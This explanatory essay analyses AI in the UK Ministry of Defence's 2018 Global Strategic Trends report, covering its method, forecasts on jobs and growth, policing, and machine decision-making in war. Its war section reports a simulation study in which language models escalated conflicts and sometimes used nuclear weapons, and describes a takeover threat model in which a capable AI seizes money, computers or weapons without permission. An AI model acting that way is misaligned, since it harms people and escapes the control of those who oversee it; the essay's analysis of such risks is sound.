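# Artificial intelligence in the UK Ministry of Defence's Global Strategic Trends: The Future Starts Today (2018)

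## How the Ministry of Defence made the report

*Global Strategic Trends: The Future Starts Today* is a UK Ministry of Defence study of how the world might develop up to about 2050. The ministry's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), published it in October 2018. It is the sixth edition of a series that began in 2003, and DCDC calls it GST 6 for short. It has roughly 270 pages, with five thematic chapters covering climate, population, trade, law and war, and thirteen regional chapters. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that can perceive, reason, learn and plan, has no chapter of its own. DCDC discussed it in the chapters on the economy, government and conflict, and named it as one of 16 subjects with the potential to change humanity profoundly.

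The report is for people in the ministry and the rest of government who make long-term plans. They have to commit money decades ahead. Weapon systems can take more than 15 years to design and acquire and may then stay in service for another 20 to 30, as DCDC pointed out in an earlier edition, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Trends* (2007). DCDC says on page 7 of GST 6 that it wrote the report because planners who lack a common picture of the future tend to assume one that suits their existing plans. It adds that nobody can predict the future and that the study is "an aid to thinking" about it.

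### DCDC and the earlier editions

The series goes back to the 1998 Strategic Defence Review, in which the government said that the ministry needed to set out the future conditions its forces would face. The ministry started a research programme in 2001 and published the first edition in 2003. The review also led to DCDC, which was first called the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre. It took the name DCDC in April 2006, according to Powerbase's wiki article *Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre*, and has since become Defence Futures and Force Design. Besides forecasting, it writes doctrine, the agreed principles by which British forces operate, and concepts, which are proposals for how they might operate later.

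The cover of the UK Ministry of Defence's pamphlet *Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre* (2016) describes DCDC as the ministry's "independent think tank". DCDC is part of the ministry, so it is not independent in the ordinary sense. It uses the word more narrowly. According to the 2007 edition of *Global Strategic Trends*, the team works apart from routine staff business and defence decision-making so that lobbying and current fashions have less influence on what it writes.

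The second edition had only limited internal circulation, as slides by the UK Ministry of Defence (2016) show. The third edition (2007) looked ahead to 2036, the fourth (2010) to 2040, and the fifth (June 2014) to 2045.

The fifth edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2014) had a chapter called "Automation and work", in which DCDC wrote mostly about robots, or "unmanned systems". It expected them to be as widespread in 2045 as computers were in 2014, and thought that mass unemployment and social unrest could follow. It discussed AI mainly as a way to improve machines. For instance, AI would probably make a virtual telephone operator indistinguishable from a human one by 2045. In the chapter on education, DCDC said it found it difficult to imagine machines developing new ideas, dealing empathetically with people or taking responsibility by that date. It expected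 western countries to keep humans in charge of military decisions for ethical reasons, but warned that others might not.

Four years later, the emphasis had changed. GST 6 has no chapter on automation, and its list of 16 subjects has separate entries for "Harnessing artificial intelligence" and for automation and the workforce.

### From 42 topics to five chapters

Work on GST 6 began in early 2016, and DCDC describes the process on pages 7 to 9. The Futures Team, which does DCDC's long-range research, first reviewed earlier editions for gaps, inconsistencies and lasting trends. It then searched the literature for the future-focused topics that had attracted the most interest since 2014, measured by number of publications. An online survey gathered ideas from an unstated number of people on five continents. Academics, officials, companies and non-profit bodies tested the candidate topics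 at a workshop, which produced a list of 39. The team added three more during the research, for a total of 42.

Counting publications is a sensible way to find topics people are already discussing, but it works poorly for finding those they have missed. AI was bound to pass that filter. Simon Cole, who ran the Futures Team's work as DCDC's Assistant Head (Futures), gave a talk at the University of Queensland while the edition was still being prepared, and the notice for it already described AI as "coming of age" and automating many mid-skilled jobs. A development that hardly anyone had written about by 2016 could have entered only through the survey or the workshop. The 2016 search therefore ran some risk of repeating what was already being discussed. In the 2007 foreword, Rear Admiral Chris Parry, then head of DCDC, had scorned commentators who pick up the latest fashion and "merely tell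 people what is already happening".

Each topic then went to one member of the team, who did another literature review, followed it with workshops and interviews, and in most cases commissioned at least one outside paper. DCDC commissioned more than 70 pieces of academic research from 42 institutions. The Department for International Development, then the ministry for overseas aid, did the groundwork for two topics, and the New Zealand Defence Force supplied two papers. Officers from Australia, Germany, Finland and Sweden worked in the Futures Team throughout. For each topic, the researcher then identified the trends, projected them forward, using data where that made sense, and put the results into a single paper.

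DCDC tested the results at workshops and seminars with academics, other departments and partners in over 40 countries. Its own analysis team also "red teamed" the work, challenging its logic and looking for contradictions and poor evidence. This was a useful check, but the red team and the team whose work it tested both belonged to DCDC. On page 8, DCDC describes the check but gives no example of a claim that was changed or removed because of it, so an outsider cannot judge how rigorous it was.

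What remained was too much for one readable volume: 27 thematic topics, plus oceans and space. (The other 13 topics, by subtraction, must be the regions.) DCDC merged the thematic material into five chapters, which deal with the environment and natural resources, population and human development, the economy (including industry and information), government and the law, and war and security.

While doing so, it ran a cross-impact analysis, examining how each main trend affects the others. It chose a style it calls "journalistic", with the findings in continuous prose and the deductions for defence in bold. Because of the merging, GST 6 mentions AI throughout but never discusses it fully in one place. Readers have to piece together DCDC's view of AI from remarks about jobs in one chapter and weapons in another.

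### Trends, discontinuities and future worlds

DCDC defines a trend as a discernible pattern of change, and the basic method of the whole series is trend extrapolation, which means projecting such a pattern forward in time. Demographers can do this with some confidence, and the 2018 edition projects a world population of around 9.8 billion by 2050. DCDC applies the same method to AI on page 12, where it expects processing power, connectivity and the volume and variety of data to keep growing exponentially, and expects that growth to drive the development of AI. This gives a direction and some sense of speed, but it can't establish what the machines will be able to do in any particular year, because computing power does not determine ability as directly as births determine population.

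DCDC had already received feedback that an approach based on trends makes the future look too smooth. One remedy was to pay more attention to discontinuities, events that change the path of a trend or end it. The examples on page 14 include a major war, a financial crisis, the destruction of undersea cables and the spread of a disruptive technology, "such as artificial intelligence or genomic editing". AI is therefore on both sides of DCDC's main distinction, as the product of a steady trend on page 12 and as a possible discontinuity on page 14. Both can be true, because computing power may grow smoothly for years and then upset the labour market quite suddenly once some product becomes cheap enough. DCDC does not say in the executive summary what would turn the steady trend into a discontinuity, which is much of what matters to planners about AI.

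DCDC also sorted surprises into categories named after animals. Brigadier Ewen Murchison, its Head of Futures and Strategic Analysis, explained them at a security conference but did not say which one AI belonged to. City Security Magazine reported his explanation in *Global Strategic Trends for security*. A black swan is an almost unpredictable event with a major impact, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. A black jellyfish is a problem that people think they understand until it proves more complicated, and Murchison gave the example of resistance to antimicrobial drugs. A black elephant is a problem in plain view that no one wants to deal with.

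The larger remedy was a set of four scenarios called "future worlds", new in this edition, which DCDC produced with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research body. DCDC built the scenarios by asking how far states keep power and how far the various actors cooperate (page 21). It took the approach partly from a 2016 study by the Australian Department of Defence.

| | Actors mostly cooperate | Actors mostly compete |
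|---|---|---|
| **States hold most of the power** | Multilateralism | Multipolarity |
| **Power is spread among states, companies, large cities and others** | Network of actors | Fragmentation |

Every thematic chapter ends by describing how its most important trends might develop in each of these four worlds. DCDC adds "watch points", which are signs that part of a world is emerging, and a list of possible discontinuities. It does not say that any world is more likely than the others, and it expects features of one to appear in another.

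Neither question is about technology, and in each world the politics determine the pace and purpose of innovation. In multipolarity, for example, rival blocs put their research money into security, feel fewer ethical constraints and develop technology more slowly. This is a reasonable way to think about who would control AI, but none of the four worlds starts with AI developing much faster or slower than expected and changing the politics.

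From this material, DCDC identified 16 focus areas, the subjects where it saw the greatest potential for profound change to humanity, and 40 strategic implications, the issues that someone will have to address. Three of the implications fall under AI. One is that Britain needs to work with its partners and allies to develop a technical, legal and ethical framework for using AI. DCDC planned to explore selected implications further in separate projects, some of them classified.

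### The impact and uncertainty chart

The other new feature of GST 6 is a chart on page 10, on which DCDC plotted all 16 focus areas by impact, meaning the scale of the effect, and uncertainty, meaning whether "the impact will be realised or not". The size of each marker shows the variance of the assessment, so a large marker means that the judgements behind it were widely spread. DCDC drew on "multiple inputs" for these judgements. It names only one, a crowd-sourced survey, and does not say how many people answered or how much weight their answers carried.

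"Harnessing artificial intelligence" is number 1 in the key to the chart, where the numbers match names to markers. DCDC does not describe them as a ranking, and the executive summary lists the same 16 areas in a different order, with climate change first and AI eleventh. The position of marker 1 on the chart shows what DCDC and its respondents thought of AI, but the pages that introduce the chart do not discuss the position of any marker. The axes have no figures, so a reader can only see that one subject sits higher or further along than another.

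General Sir Nick Carter, then Chief of the Defence Staff, and Stephen Lovegrove, the ministry's senior civil servant, wrote in the foreword that the analysis "helps to quantify how confident we can be" about the main drivers of change. This seems too generous. The report describes the size of a marker as the variance of an assessment on page 9, but as DCDC's confidence in that assessment on page 11. Variance and confidence are different, because respondents can agree closely and still be wrong. The entry on AI has a more serious problem, which is that "Harnessing artificial intelligence" doesn't name a specific event. One respondent may have been rating the effect on jobs and another the effect on weapons, and nothing that happened later could show whether the resulting position on the chart was right. The chart is useful for deciding what to discuss first, and DCDC kept a version of it in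 the seventh edition of *Global Strategic Trends* (2024).

### DCDC's view, without probabilities

The findings are DCDC's own, and it states on page 2 of GST 6 that they do not represent official government or ministry policy. Officials paid attention to the work, however. Carter and Lovegrove commended it to its readers, and DCDC quotes a House of Commons briefing paper that counted the series among the main contributions to the 2015 national security strategy. But DCDC's statement that Britain needs a legal and ethical framework for AI is advice from a think tank, which no minister had promised to follow.

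DCDC also does not say how probable any of its findings are. The 2007 edition did, using a table that gave certain words fixed meanings: "will" meant a probability above 95%, "likely" above 60%, "may" above 10% and "unlikely" below 10%. That edition had over 500 outcomes, enough to check later whether more than 60% of those DCDC called "likely" had happened. DCDC dropped the practice in the fifth edition, and in the sixth it explained on page 8 that such figures would be "simplistic, and probably misleading".

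DCDC has some reason to use words instead of percentages. There is no record of past forecasts about AI in 2050 from which to calculate a percentage, and a number printed in a government document looks more solid than it is. But the words still express the same guess. "Likely" means more probable than not, and each reader has to decide how much more.

On page 17 of GST 6, DCDC writes that AI "could challenge traditional notions of work, and maybe even human purpose". Because it only says "could", DCDC would be right whether hardly anyone has a job in 2050 or people work much as they did in 2018. Replacing "could" with "is likely to" would make the claim firmer but nearly as hard to judge right or wrong. If DCDC made three such claims about AI and one failed, the result would be acceptable under the 2007 table, since two out of three is more than 60%. Without the table, readers can't tell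 whether that record is good or bad.

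## What the report said about AI in work, the economy and government

The entry "Harnessing artificial intelligence" on page 17 of the report comes closest to summarising DCDC's view of AI. It starts with the growth in data as more people and devices go online. Developers use this data to build machine-learning algorithms, which find patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. DCDC expected culture, government policy and commercial developments to determine how quickly people adopted AI, and thought good data management would be vital to exploiting it.

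This is a fair description of AI in 2018, but it leaves out computing power, which on page 12 DCDC put first among the causes of AI progress. It also leaves out the possibility of people losing control of an AI system, which DCDC raised only in the chapter on war.

DCDC wanted Britain to develop a legal and ethical framework with its allies. It also advised governments to join the debate to build public trust in AI, and warned that a country that fails to understand AI may give its competitors an advantage. The advice about trust assumes that AI will deserve it. Agreeing rules with allies takes years, and a government worried about its rivals has a reason not to wait, but DCDC does not say whether the framework or the competition should take priority.

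### Three stages of machine intelligence

On page 93, DCDC divides the development of AI into three stages. In "assisted intelligence", machines such as autopilots and computers that look for patterns in large data sets help workers with tasks. DCDC thought the most advanced machines of 2018 were at this stage. In "augmented intelligence", which it expected "in the coming decades", people and machines make decisions together. In "autonomous intelligence", machines think and act by themselves.

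These stages describe how much a machine does without a person, not how many kinds of things it can do. An autopilot, for example, can fly for hours unaided but can do nothing else. The executive summary and the chapters on the economy, government and war do not mention general-purpose AI (AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks) by that or any similar name. DCDC is inconsistent about autonomy. On page 92 it describes a Siemens factory in Germany where machines and computers already handled 75% of operations "autonomously", but on page 93 it puts autonomous intelligence decades away.

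DCDC writes that "many researchers" believe autonomous intelligence will arrive by 2050, and repeats the claim in large type in the margin. This is the most important date in the report's treatment of AI, but the support for it is thin. The footnote cites only *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, a popular book in which James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, warns about the dangers of AI. Barrat may well have spoken to many researchers, but DCDC gives no page number and does not say how many held this view or how confident they were.

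The date now looks late, at least for some kinds of work. Augmented intelligence arrived within years rather than decades and is ordinary office practice in late 2026. AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry it out step by step, can often complete software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. People still choose the goals and check many of the results, so autonomous intelligence has arguably not arrived under a strict definition, and DCDC's own definition is too loose to settle the question. Its advice about skills has also held up unevenly. It expected augmented intelligence to favour people with emotional intelligence, creativity, persuasion and innovation, but AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

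The report gives only three words to a much larger change, "development of singularity", which is the last item in a list of discontinuities on page 103, below a new reserve currency and the sudden closure of trade choke points. DCDC does not explain the term, which usually means a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow or predict the results. The watch points on the same page include the number of jobs being automated and the growth of human-machine teams. They do not include how much AI contributes to AI research, where a singularity would presumably show first, so a planner who took the item seriously would not know what to look for.

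DCDC did better on machine consciousness. On page 121, the report says that sentient machines would raise moral questions on which countries would struggle to agree but that, "perhaps more plausibly", people will build machines that many others believe to be sentient, and some will become strongly attached to them. This separates whether a machine is sentient, which nobody knows how to establish, from how people will respond to it, which is easier to forecast. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that he believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. DCDC had expected the strongest attachments to be to robots with appealing features, such as those that care for people, whereas LaMDA had no body.

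### Jobs

On page 92, DCDC says automation puts more than half of all jobs "at risk" over the next 30 years in many Asian, African and Middle Eastern countries. China could be the hardest hit because so many of its people work in manufacturing. In developed countries, the proportion of jobs "that will be automated" could be between 20% and 40%. The footnote cites the March 2017 *UK Economic Outlook* by PwC, an accountancy and consultancy firm.

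The difference in wording between those two estimates matters. A job is at risk if a machine could do most of its tasks, but whether an employer buys the machine depends on its price, the worker's wage, the law and what customers will accept. Where wages are low, a machine has to be very cheap to be worth buying. The figures for poorer countries, which are the highest, therefore probably overstate actual job losses the most.

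Since the period runs to about 2050, nobody can check these forecasts yet. A shorter-term forecast appears on page 87, where DCDC expected machines to take over 30% of jobs in investment and retail banking "in the next few years". DCDC gives no source and does not say which countries it means, or whether the 30% includes bank clerks who stay at the bank but whose jobs change completely.

DCDC's claims about the past are better supported. Since the early 1990s, many industrialised countries have gained high-skilled and low-skilled jobs and lost those in the middle, such as factory work. DCDC illustrates this with a chart of figures for 1995 to 2015 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and expects the income gap to widen as a result. In the chart's heading, it attributes the whole change to automation, although companies were also moving factories abroad in those years.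 The pattern may not continue, because it comes from machines that replaced routine work. The AI systems of 2026 write, program and analyse documents, which are tasks that high-skilled workers do.

On pages 93 and 94, DCDC sets out how automation might damage an economy that adopts it successfully:

1. Businesses automate, and their costs fall.
2. Competition pushes prices down until each sale brings in very little profit.
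3. Only companies that sell in huge numbers can make money, so they grow and absorb their rivals.
4. The monopolies that result employ fewer people, and wealth collects in a few hands.

The report then argues that economies should "eventually" rebalance, because companies need customers and customers need incomes. This is the weakest step in the argument, because each company is better off cutting its own staff and selling to people employed by others, even though companies as a whole need customers with wages. No company has a reason to hire people just to keep demand up. If the economy rebalances, it will be because new kinds of work appear or governments step in.

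DCDC suggests that new jobs might come in fields where people most value the human part, such as sport, crafts and "arguably, politics". As options for governments, it mentions nationalising industries, taxing capital and paying everyone a wage whether they work or not, "as in Finland". Finland had no such system, but in 2017 and 2018 it ran a trial that paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. DCDC gives all these remedies one sentence and does not estimate their cost.

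The report's best point about work is about the speed of change. The industrial revolution destroyed many livelihoods even though it took several decades, and DCDC expected the next transition to be faster, with a greater risk of upheaval and violent protest. If governments managed it well, people could have more leisure and less drudgery. The point about speed is useful to planners because it holds whichever estimate of total job losses is right. Losing a tenth of its jobs in three years may be harder for an economy than losing a third over 40 years, which leaves time to retrain some workers and let others retire.

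### Growth and investment

*Global Strategic Trends* says on page 101 that AI could add almost $15.7 trillion, or 14%, to the global economy by 2030. It credits only Visual Capitalist, a website that publishes infographics, under a chart that divides the sum by region. The estimate comes from PwC's study *Sizing the Prize*. PwC's news release *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements* (2017) described AI as the biggest commercial opportunity in the economy. The source matters because PwC sells advice to companies that are adopting AI.

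PwC meant that world output in 2030 would be 14% higher than it would have been without the gains from AI, not that the economy would grow by 14% between 2017 and 2030. According to Consulting.us' *AI set to add potential $15.7 trillion to global economy* (2019), $6.6 trillion would come from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumers buying more, because AI would make products better and more personal. Economists will not be able to check the total directly, even in 2031, because they will have figures only for what actually happened. DCDC improved on its source in one respect, by changing PwC's "will" to "could".

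DCDC expected China to gain the most from AI, and the chart showed a gain of $7 trillion. Nine pages earlier, DCDC had said that automation might hit Chinese workers hardest. Both could happen, because a country's output can rise while many of its people lose their wages. How those people fare would then depend on who receives the gains.

The investment forecast, also on page 101, shows what can go wrong with trend extrapolation. DCDC says that funding for AI start-ups rose from $0.1 billion in 2009 to $1.2 billion in 2015, and that "if the trend continues" they could secure hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, by 2050. It gives no source for the two figures, and two data points can fit very different trends.

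If AI start-up funding grows by the same percentage every year, it is multiplied each year by the sixth root of 12, or about 1.51, which is 51% growth. Annual funding then passes $100 billion in 2026 and reaches $2.4 quadrillion in 2050. That is more than eleven times the size of the world economy in 2050, which DCDC's chart on page 84 puts at $205 trillion. If funding instead grows by the same amount every year, it rises by about $0.18 billion annually and is still below $8 billion in 2050, with a total of about $160 billion from 2009 to 2050.

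| Year | Same percentage each year | Same amount each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2026 | about $114 billion | about $3.2 billion |
| 2050 | about $2.4 quadrillion | about $7.6 billion |

The forecast of "hundreds of billions" does not follow from the trend. DCDC must have assumed that growth would be fast and then slow down, which is sensible, but the forecast depends entirely on this assumption and DCDC does not state it. The straight-line projection has already proved too low. In March 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a single funding round of $40 billion, more than five times what that projection gives for all AI start-ups in 2050. If anything, DCDC's forecast now looks cautious.

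Projecting past growth forward to 2050 works better for industrial robots, which DCDC discusses on page 92, than for AI start-ups. The number of robots in use rose by 59% between 2010 and 2015, to about 1.5 million. At that rate there would be nearly 40 million in 2050, which fits the lower part of DCDC's forecast of "tens if not hundreds of millions". Robots had been on sale for decades by 2015, and their numbers were growing at about 10% a year. The number of AI start-ups was growing five times as fast from almost nothing, which is too fast to last 35 years.

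Page 101 also has some technical mistakes. DCDC describes reinforcement learning as "modelled loosely on the neurons of human brains", but that describes neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Developers often use the two together, which may explain the confusion.

DCDC cites a 2017 article from the news site Quartz for its claim that AI had outperformed people at identifying faces. The article is about ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to train and test programs on recognising objects and animals. The claim may be true of some face tests, but ImageNet does not test face identification. DCDC also claims that AI had beaten the world champion at the board game Go, citing a paper in *Nature* dated 28 January 2016. That paper reported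 that the program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion. AlphaGo did not play Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, until March.

None of these mistakes changes a forecast, but they are all in the paragraph that serves as the report's main description of what AI could do at the time. A specialist would have caught them in a few minutes. DCDC checked the report with academics and partners in over 40 countries, but apparently no specialist checked this page.

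### Government, policing and the law

DCDC notes on page 109 that traditional taxes will not pay for public services if automation leaves too few people in employment. On page 103, it lists "automation-driven fiscal collapse" as a possible discontinuity and says that states may have to change how they tax, distribute wealth and educate people. It thinks these changes would be especially hard for countries with short election cycles.

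The argument is sound for a country that relies on taxing wages, but an obvious reply is to tax capital, a remedy DCDC lists on page 94 and does not connect to this problem. The argument is also hard to reconcile with page 108, where DCDC expects governments in developing countries to collect more tax as digital payments bring more people into the formal economy. Many of those countries are in the regions where it said over half of jobs were at risk, so if both forecasts are right, their governments will get better at collecting tax while many of their taxpayers lose their jobs.

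DCDC devotes one sentence, on page 109, to the use of AI inside government, writing that AI "may even" help officials to develop, carry out and evaluate policies. A machine could do much of the evaluation, which means comparing results with a goal that someone has already set. Developing a policy is very different because it means choosing between people's interests, and DCDC does not discuss who would answer to voters for a choice that a machine had made.

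On page 120, DCDC says that police could use facial recognition to follow a suspect's every move in public and that algorithms might predict some crimes before they happen. It warns that citizens will contest such methods because of their right to privacy. On page 105, it says that better policing technology will make societies safer but increase the risk of repression. Its source for crime prediction is an article about China, although there was also a British example. Kent Police started using crime-prediction software in 2013 and gave it up in 2018.

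DCDC misses a different problem with these systems, which is that they learn from police records. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, so the software sends them back to the same streets, where they record more crime again. The prediction then appears correct even if those streets are no more dangerous than others.

The report's forecast for the courts has a similar problem. DCDC expected AI to sift large quantities of evidence, take over routine legal work and gradually move on to harder tasks. Online services could help people in remote places where lawyers are scarce and expensive. AI could make justice cheaper and "more consistent, objective and impartial", but also harsh, since a machine might not recognise extenuating circumstances. Greater consistency is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee impartiality, because a program trained on the decisions of biased judges would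 apply their bias consistently to everyone.

DCDC predicted on page 121 that countries were unlikely to agree quickly on rules for new technologies, so most regulation would begin at the national "or even local" level and become transnational later. It said industry and insurers might set some of the standards. In the order DCDC expected, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and the European Union adopted its AI Act, which applies in all its member countries, in 2024. Within Europe, however, the transnational law came first, since most member countries had no general AI law of their own in 2024. DCDC was thinking of global agreement and overlooked a bloc that can legislate for its members.

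### AI in the future worlds

The report's descriptions of its four future worlds include only a few lines about AI, on page 102. In the "fragmentation" world, where everyone competes and states are weak, people adopt autonomous machines without any control, and inequality grows. In the "network of actors" world, companies, cities and states try to balance human and machine labour, but inequality still increases.

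States are strong in two of the report's worlds, multilateralism and multipolarity. In multilateralism, where states cooperate through international institutions, AI and automation create "significant challenges for many governments", because ideas move freely and technology advances faster than governments can easily keep up with. DCDC says that governments find the disruption easier to manage in multipolarity, where rival blocs compete, because trade barriers between the blocs slow the technology's progress and give leaders time to adjust.

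The argument depends on rivalry slowing AI down, but the blocs' heavy spending on security research could speed it up. A government that believes its rival is about to get ahead in AI may spend enough to make up for the lost exchange of ideas. It would then face the same rapid change as in the cooperative world, without the institutions to deal with it.

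## What the report said about AI in war and reliance on machine decisions

In the study's chapter on war, DCDC describes how armed forces might come to hand over decisions to machines. It makes this argument on pages 142 to 145, under separate headings for missiles, robots, sensors and AI.

The report's discussion of AI in war begins with the speed of hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change direction in flight. This leaves defenders less time to work out whether an attack is under way and how to respond. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 30 kilometres away. The crew has 100 seconds if the missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, but only about 18 seconds if it flies at five times the speed of sound.

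AI would combine data from many sensors, including faint traces such as engine emissions, into a single picture of the battlefield for commanders. Armed machines would start under close human supervision, which would loosen as people gained confidence in them. On page 145, DCDC thinks it plausible that some countries will let an AI run their defence against hypersonic missiles. Others might let an AI command wider operations, with automated ships, aircraft and land vehicles, if they thought this would give them an overwhelming advantage.

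Navies have already taken the first of these steps, and DCDC gives the example of automatic systems that protect ships from missiles. One of them is the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy introduced in 1980 and the Royal Navy also uses. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it can find, track and fire at a missile by itself. This is one of the easiest decisions to delegate to a machine, because an object flying very fast towards a warship over open sea is rarely harmless. Even so, during an exercise in 1996, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target.

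Delegating wider command to machines is much harder to justify than delegating missile defence. A ship's crew delegates because it has only seconds to act. A general planning a campaign has hours or days, so the reason to delegate would be a hoped-for advantage, and DCDC gives no evidence that this advantage exists. It also doesn't explain why confidence in machines would grow. Armed forces mostly test their machines in peacetime, and DCDC expects capable enemies to use deception and false signals (page 144). A system could do well in every exercise and then fail against an enemy who had studied it.

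DCDC warns on page 142 that faster weapons could lead a country to retaliate after a false alert, but it doesn't consider whether a machine would be better or worse than a person at recognising one. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, using knowledge of American strategy that the warning system did not have.

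### Fear, anger and mercy

DCDC says machines might comply better with the laws of war than people because they have none of the fear, fatigue or anger that may drive a soldier in danger (page 143). But it also says a badly designed machine with too little supervision might follow bad rules rigidly and kill people without justification.

On page 145, DCDC extends the argument to the decision to go to war. An AI without ego, hubris or nationalist feeling might calculate the costs of a conflict more rationally and stop a country from acting rashly. It might also ignore human suffering and turn to violence too readily.

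The argument about soldiers is reasonable but incomplete, because soldiers also feel pity, and some refuse to fire when their orders allow it. A machine would lack mercy as well as anger. Whether it obeys the law depends on how well it can tell a fighter from a civilian, which is mostly a matter of perception.

The argument about leaders is weaker. A calm assessment of the likely losses can favour war, for example when a country is stronger than its rival now but expects to be weaker in ten years. And a proud leader who ignores his generals can also ignore a machine, unless he has already handed the decision over to it.

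Simulations provide some evidence on this. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, one at a time, run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023 and a game is a poor guide to real war, but the result does not support the idea that a machine without pride will be cautious.

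DCDC also says that "some fear" a "rogue artificial intelligence" might decide to exterminate or enslave humanity if people give machines any kind of permission to kill (page 144). It does not say who fears this or whether it agrees, and it cites no source. It also ties the danger to permission to kill. Most researchers who worry about losing control of AI are concerned instead that a very capable system with the wrong goals could get hold of money, computers or weapons without anyone's permission, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent.

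### Crashes, blackouts and misplaced trust

DCDC names two dangers of depending on automated systems, both outside the report's discussion of military AI. The first is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which is mentioned in a paragraph about banking on page 87. DCDC wrongly says that the Dow Jones index of American shares had its "largest single-day fall" in the crash. The index dropped by about 9% on 6 May 2010, but it recovered most of the loss within minutes and closed about 3% down. It had fallen by almost 23% on 19 October 1987.

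How the crash happened is more useful to military planners than its size. According to the American regulators who investigated it, an investment fund used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program based its selling speed on trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The fall stopped when the exchange's system halted trading in the contracts for five seconds.

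Each program did roughly what its designers intended, and the trouble came from how they reacted to each other. Two countries' automated defences could interact in the same way, with one side's precautions setting off the other's. No one could halt both armies the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone.

The second danger is an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys electronics. DCDC says on page 141 that a nuclear explosion at high altitude could shut down satellites and most of a country's power grid for weeks, "possibly years", and that the effects on automated systems "could be catastrophic". Terrorists could use a smaller, non-nuclear device outside a building that stores important data. Armed forces can protect their own equipment, but military AI may depend on civilian power stations, networks and data centres.

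DCDC notes that some major powers already train to fight without satellite navigation (page 142), but it doesn't make the obvious parallel suggestion that commanders practise working without AI. Officers who have spent years approving a machine's plans may not be able to make good plans of their own when the machine fails.

Neither the chapter on war nor the executive summary discusses people's tendency to trust machines too much. This is a serious gap, because the ministry had its own example of the problem. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired. A later review for the Pentagon found that the US Army had trained Patriot operators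 to trust the software.

Having a human in the decision loop did not help, because a person with a minute to judge and no independent information can do little except agree with the machine. DCDC treats confidence in machines as something that grows as they improve, but people can also become confident because they have not yet seen a system fail.

### Human control and British policy

On page 15, DCDC states that "policy, not technology" will decide whether the use of lethal force requires a human in the loop. Governments do choose which weapons to buy, but DCDC's own argument about hypersonic missiles suggests that technology will also shape their policy. If a crew has 18 seconds to respond, requiring human approval for every shot may mean losing the ship, and few governments would keep that policy for long.

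The ministry has since accepted this. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy statement of June 2022, it ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person does not have to approve each attack, but can instead supervise the weapon as it operates or set limits beforehand on where, when and against what it may fire. The ministry gave the example of defending a ship against hypersonic missiles, when a system may have to fire faster than a person can react. It was firmer about nuclear weapons, promising to keep them under human political control at all times.

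So policy did determine the outcome, but technology strongly influenced the policy. The phrase "context-appropriate" also allows very different degrees of human involvement. An officer who sets a drone's search area an hour before it attacks is involved in some sense, but knows much less about who will be there than one watching live video.

The report is also vague about people's role in general. On page 19, DCDC expects humans to remain "central to the decision-making process". On page 145, it imagines a future in which machines do most of a professional military's fighting "and key decision-making", and asks where its members would find their values and inspiration. The passages don't strictly contradict each other, because the second describes only a possibility. But DCDC never says what "central" means. If it means that people choose the aims of a war, they could be central while machines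 choose every target.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's article *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) gives a better reason to expect people to stay important. It argues that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgement more valuable, because someone still has to decide what matters. This argument applies better to planning and intelligence than to missile defence, where people have made the judgement long before the missile appears.

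### The attempt to ban autonomous weapons

DCDC found it "difficult to see" all countries wholeheartedly accepting a ban on autonomous machines that can kill, let alone enforcing one (page 144). It reasoned that nobody had a clear concept of how to use such systems, and that countries would not want to give up an advantage in a new technology (page 132). Secrecy was another problem. The experts who drew up the Tallinn Manuals, two studies of how international law applies to cyber operations, found that governments would promise to use a new technology lawfully but would not say how they meant to use it (page 130).

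This has proved right so far. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a week of United Nations talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding deal that year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The talks took place under a convention that works by consensus, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block an agreement.

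Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). DCDC had suggested on page 229 that Russia might develop a different legal and ethical framework from the West for weapons of this kind. The West was itself divided in Geneva, where, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States also helped to weaken the text.

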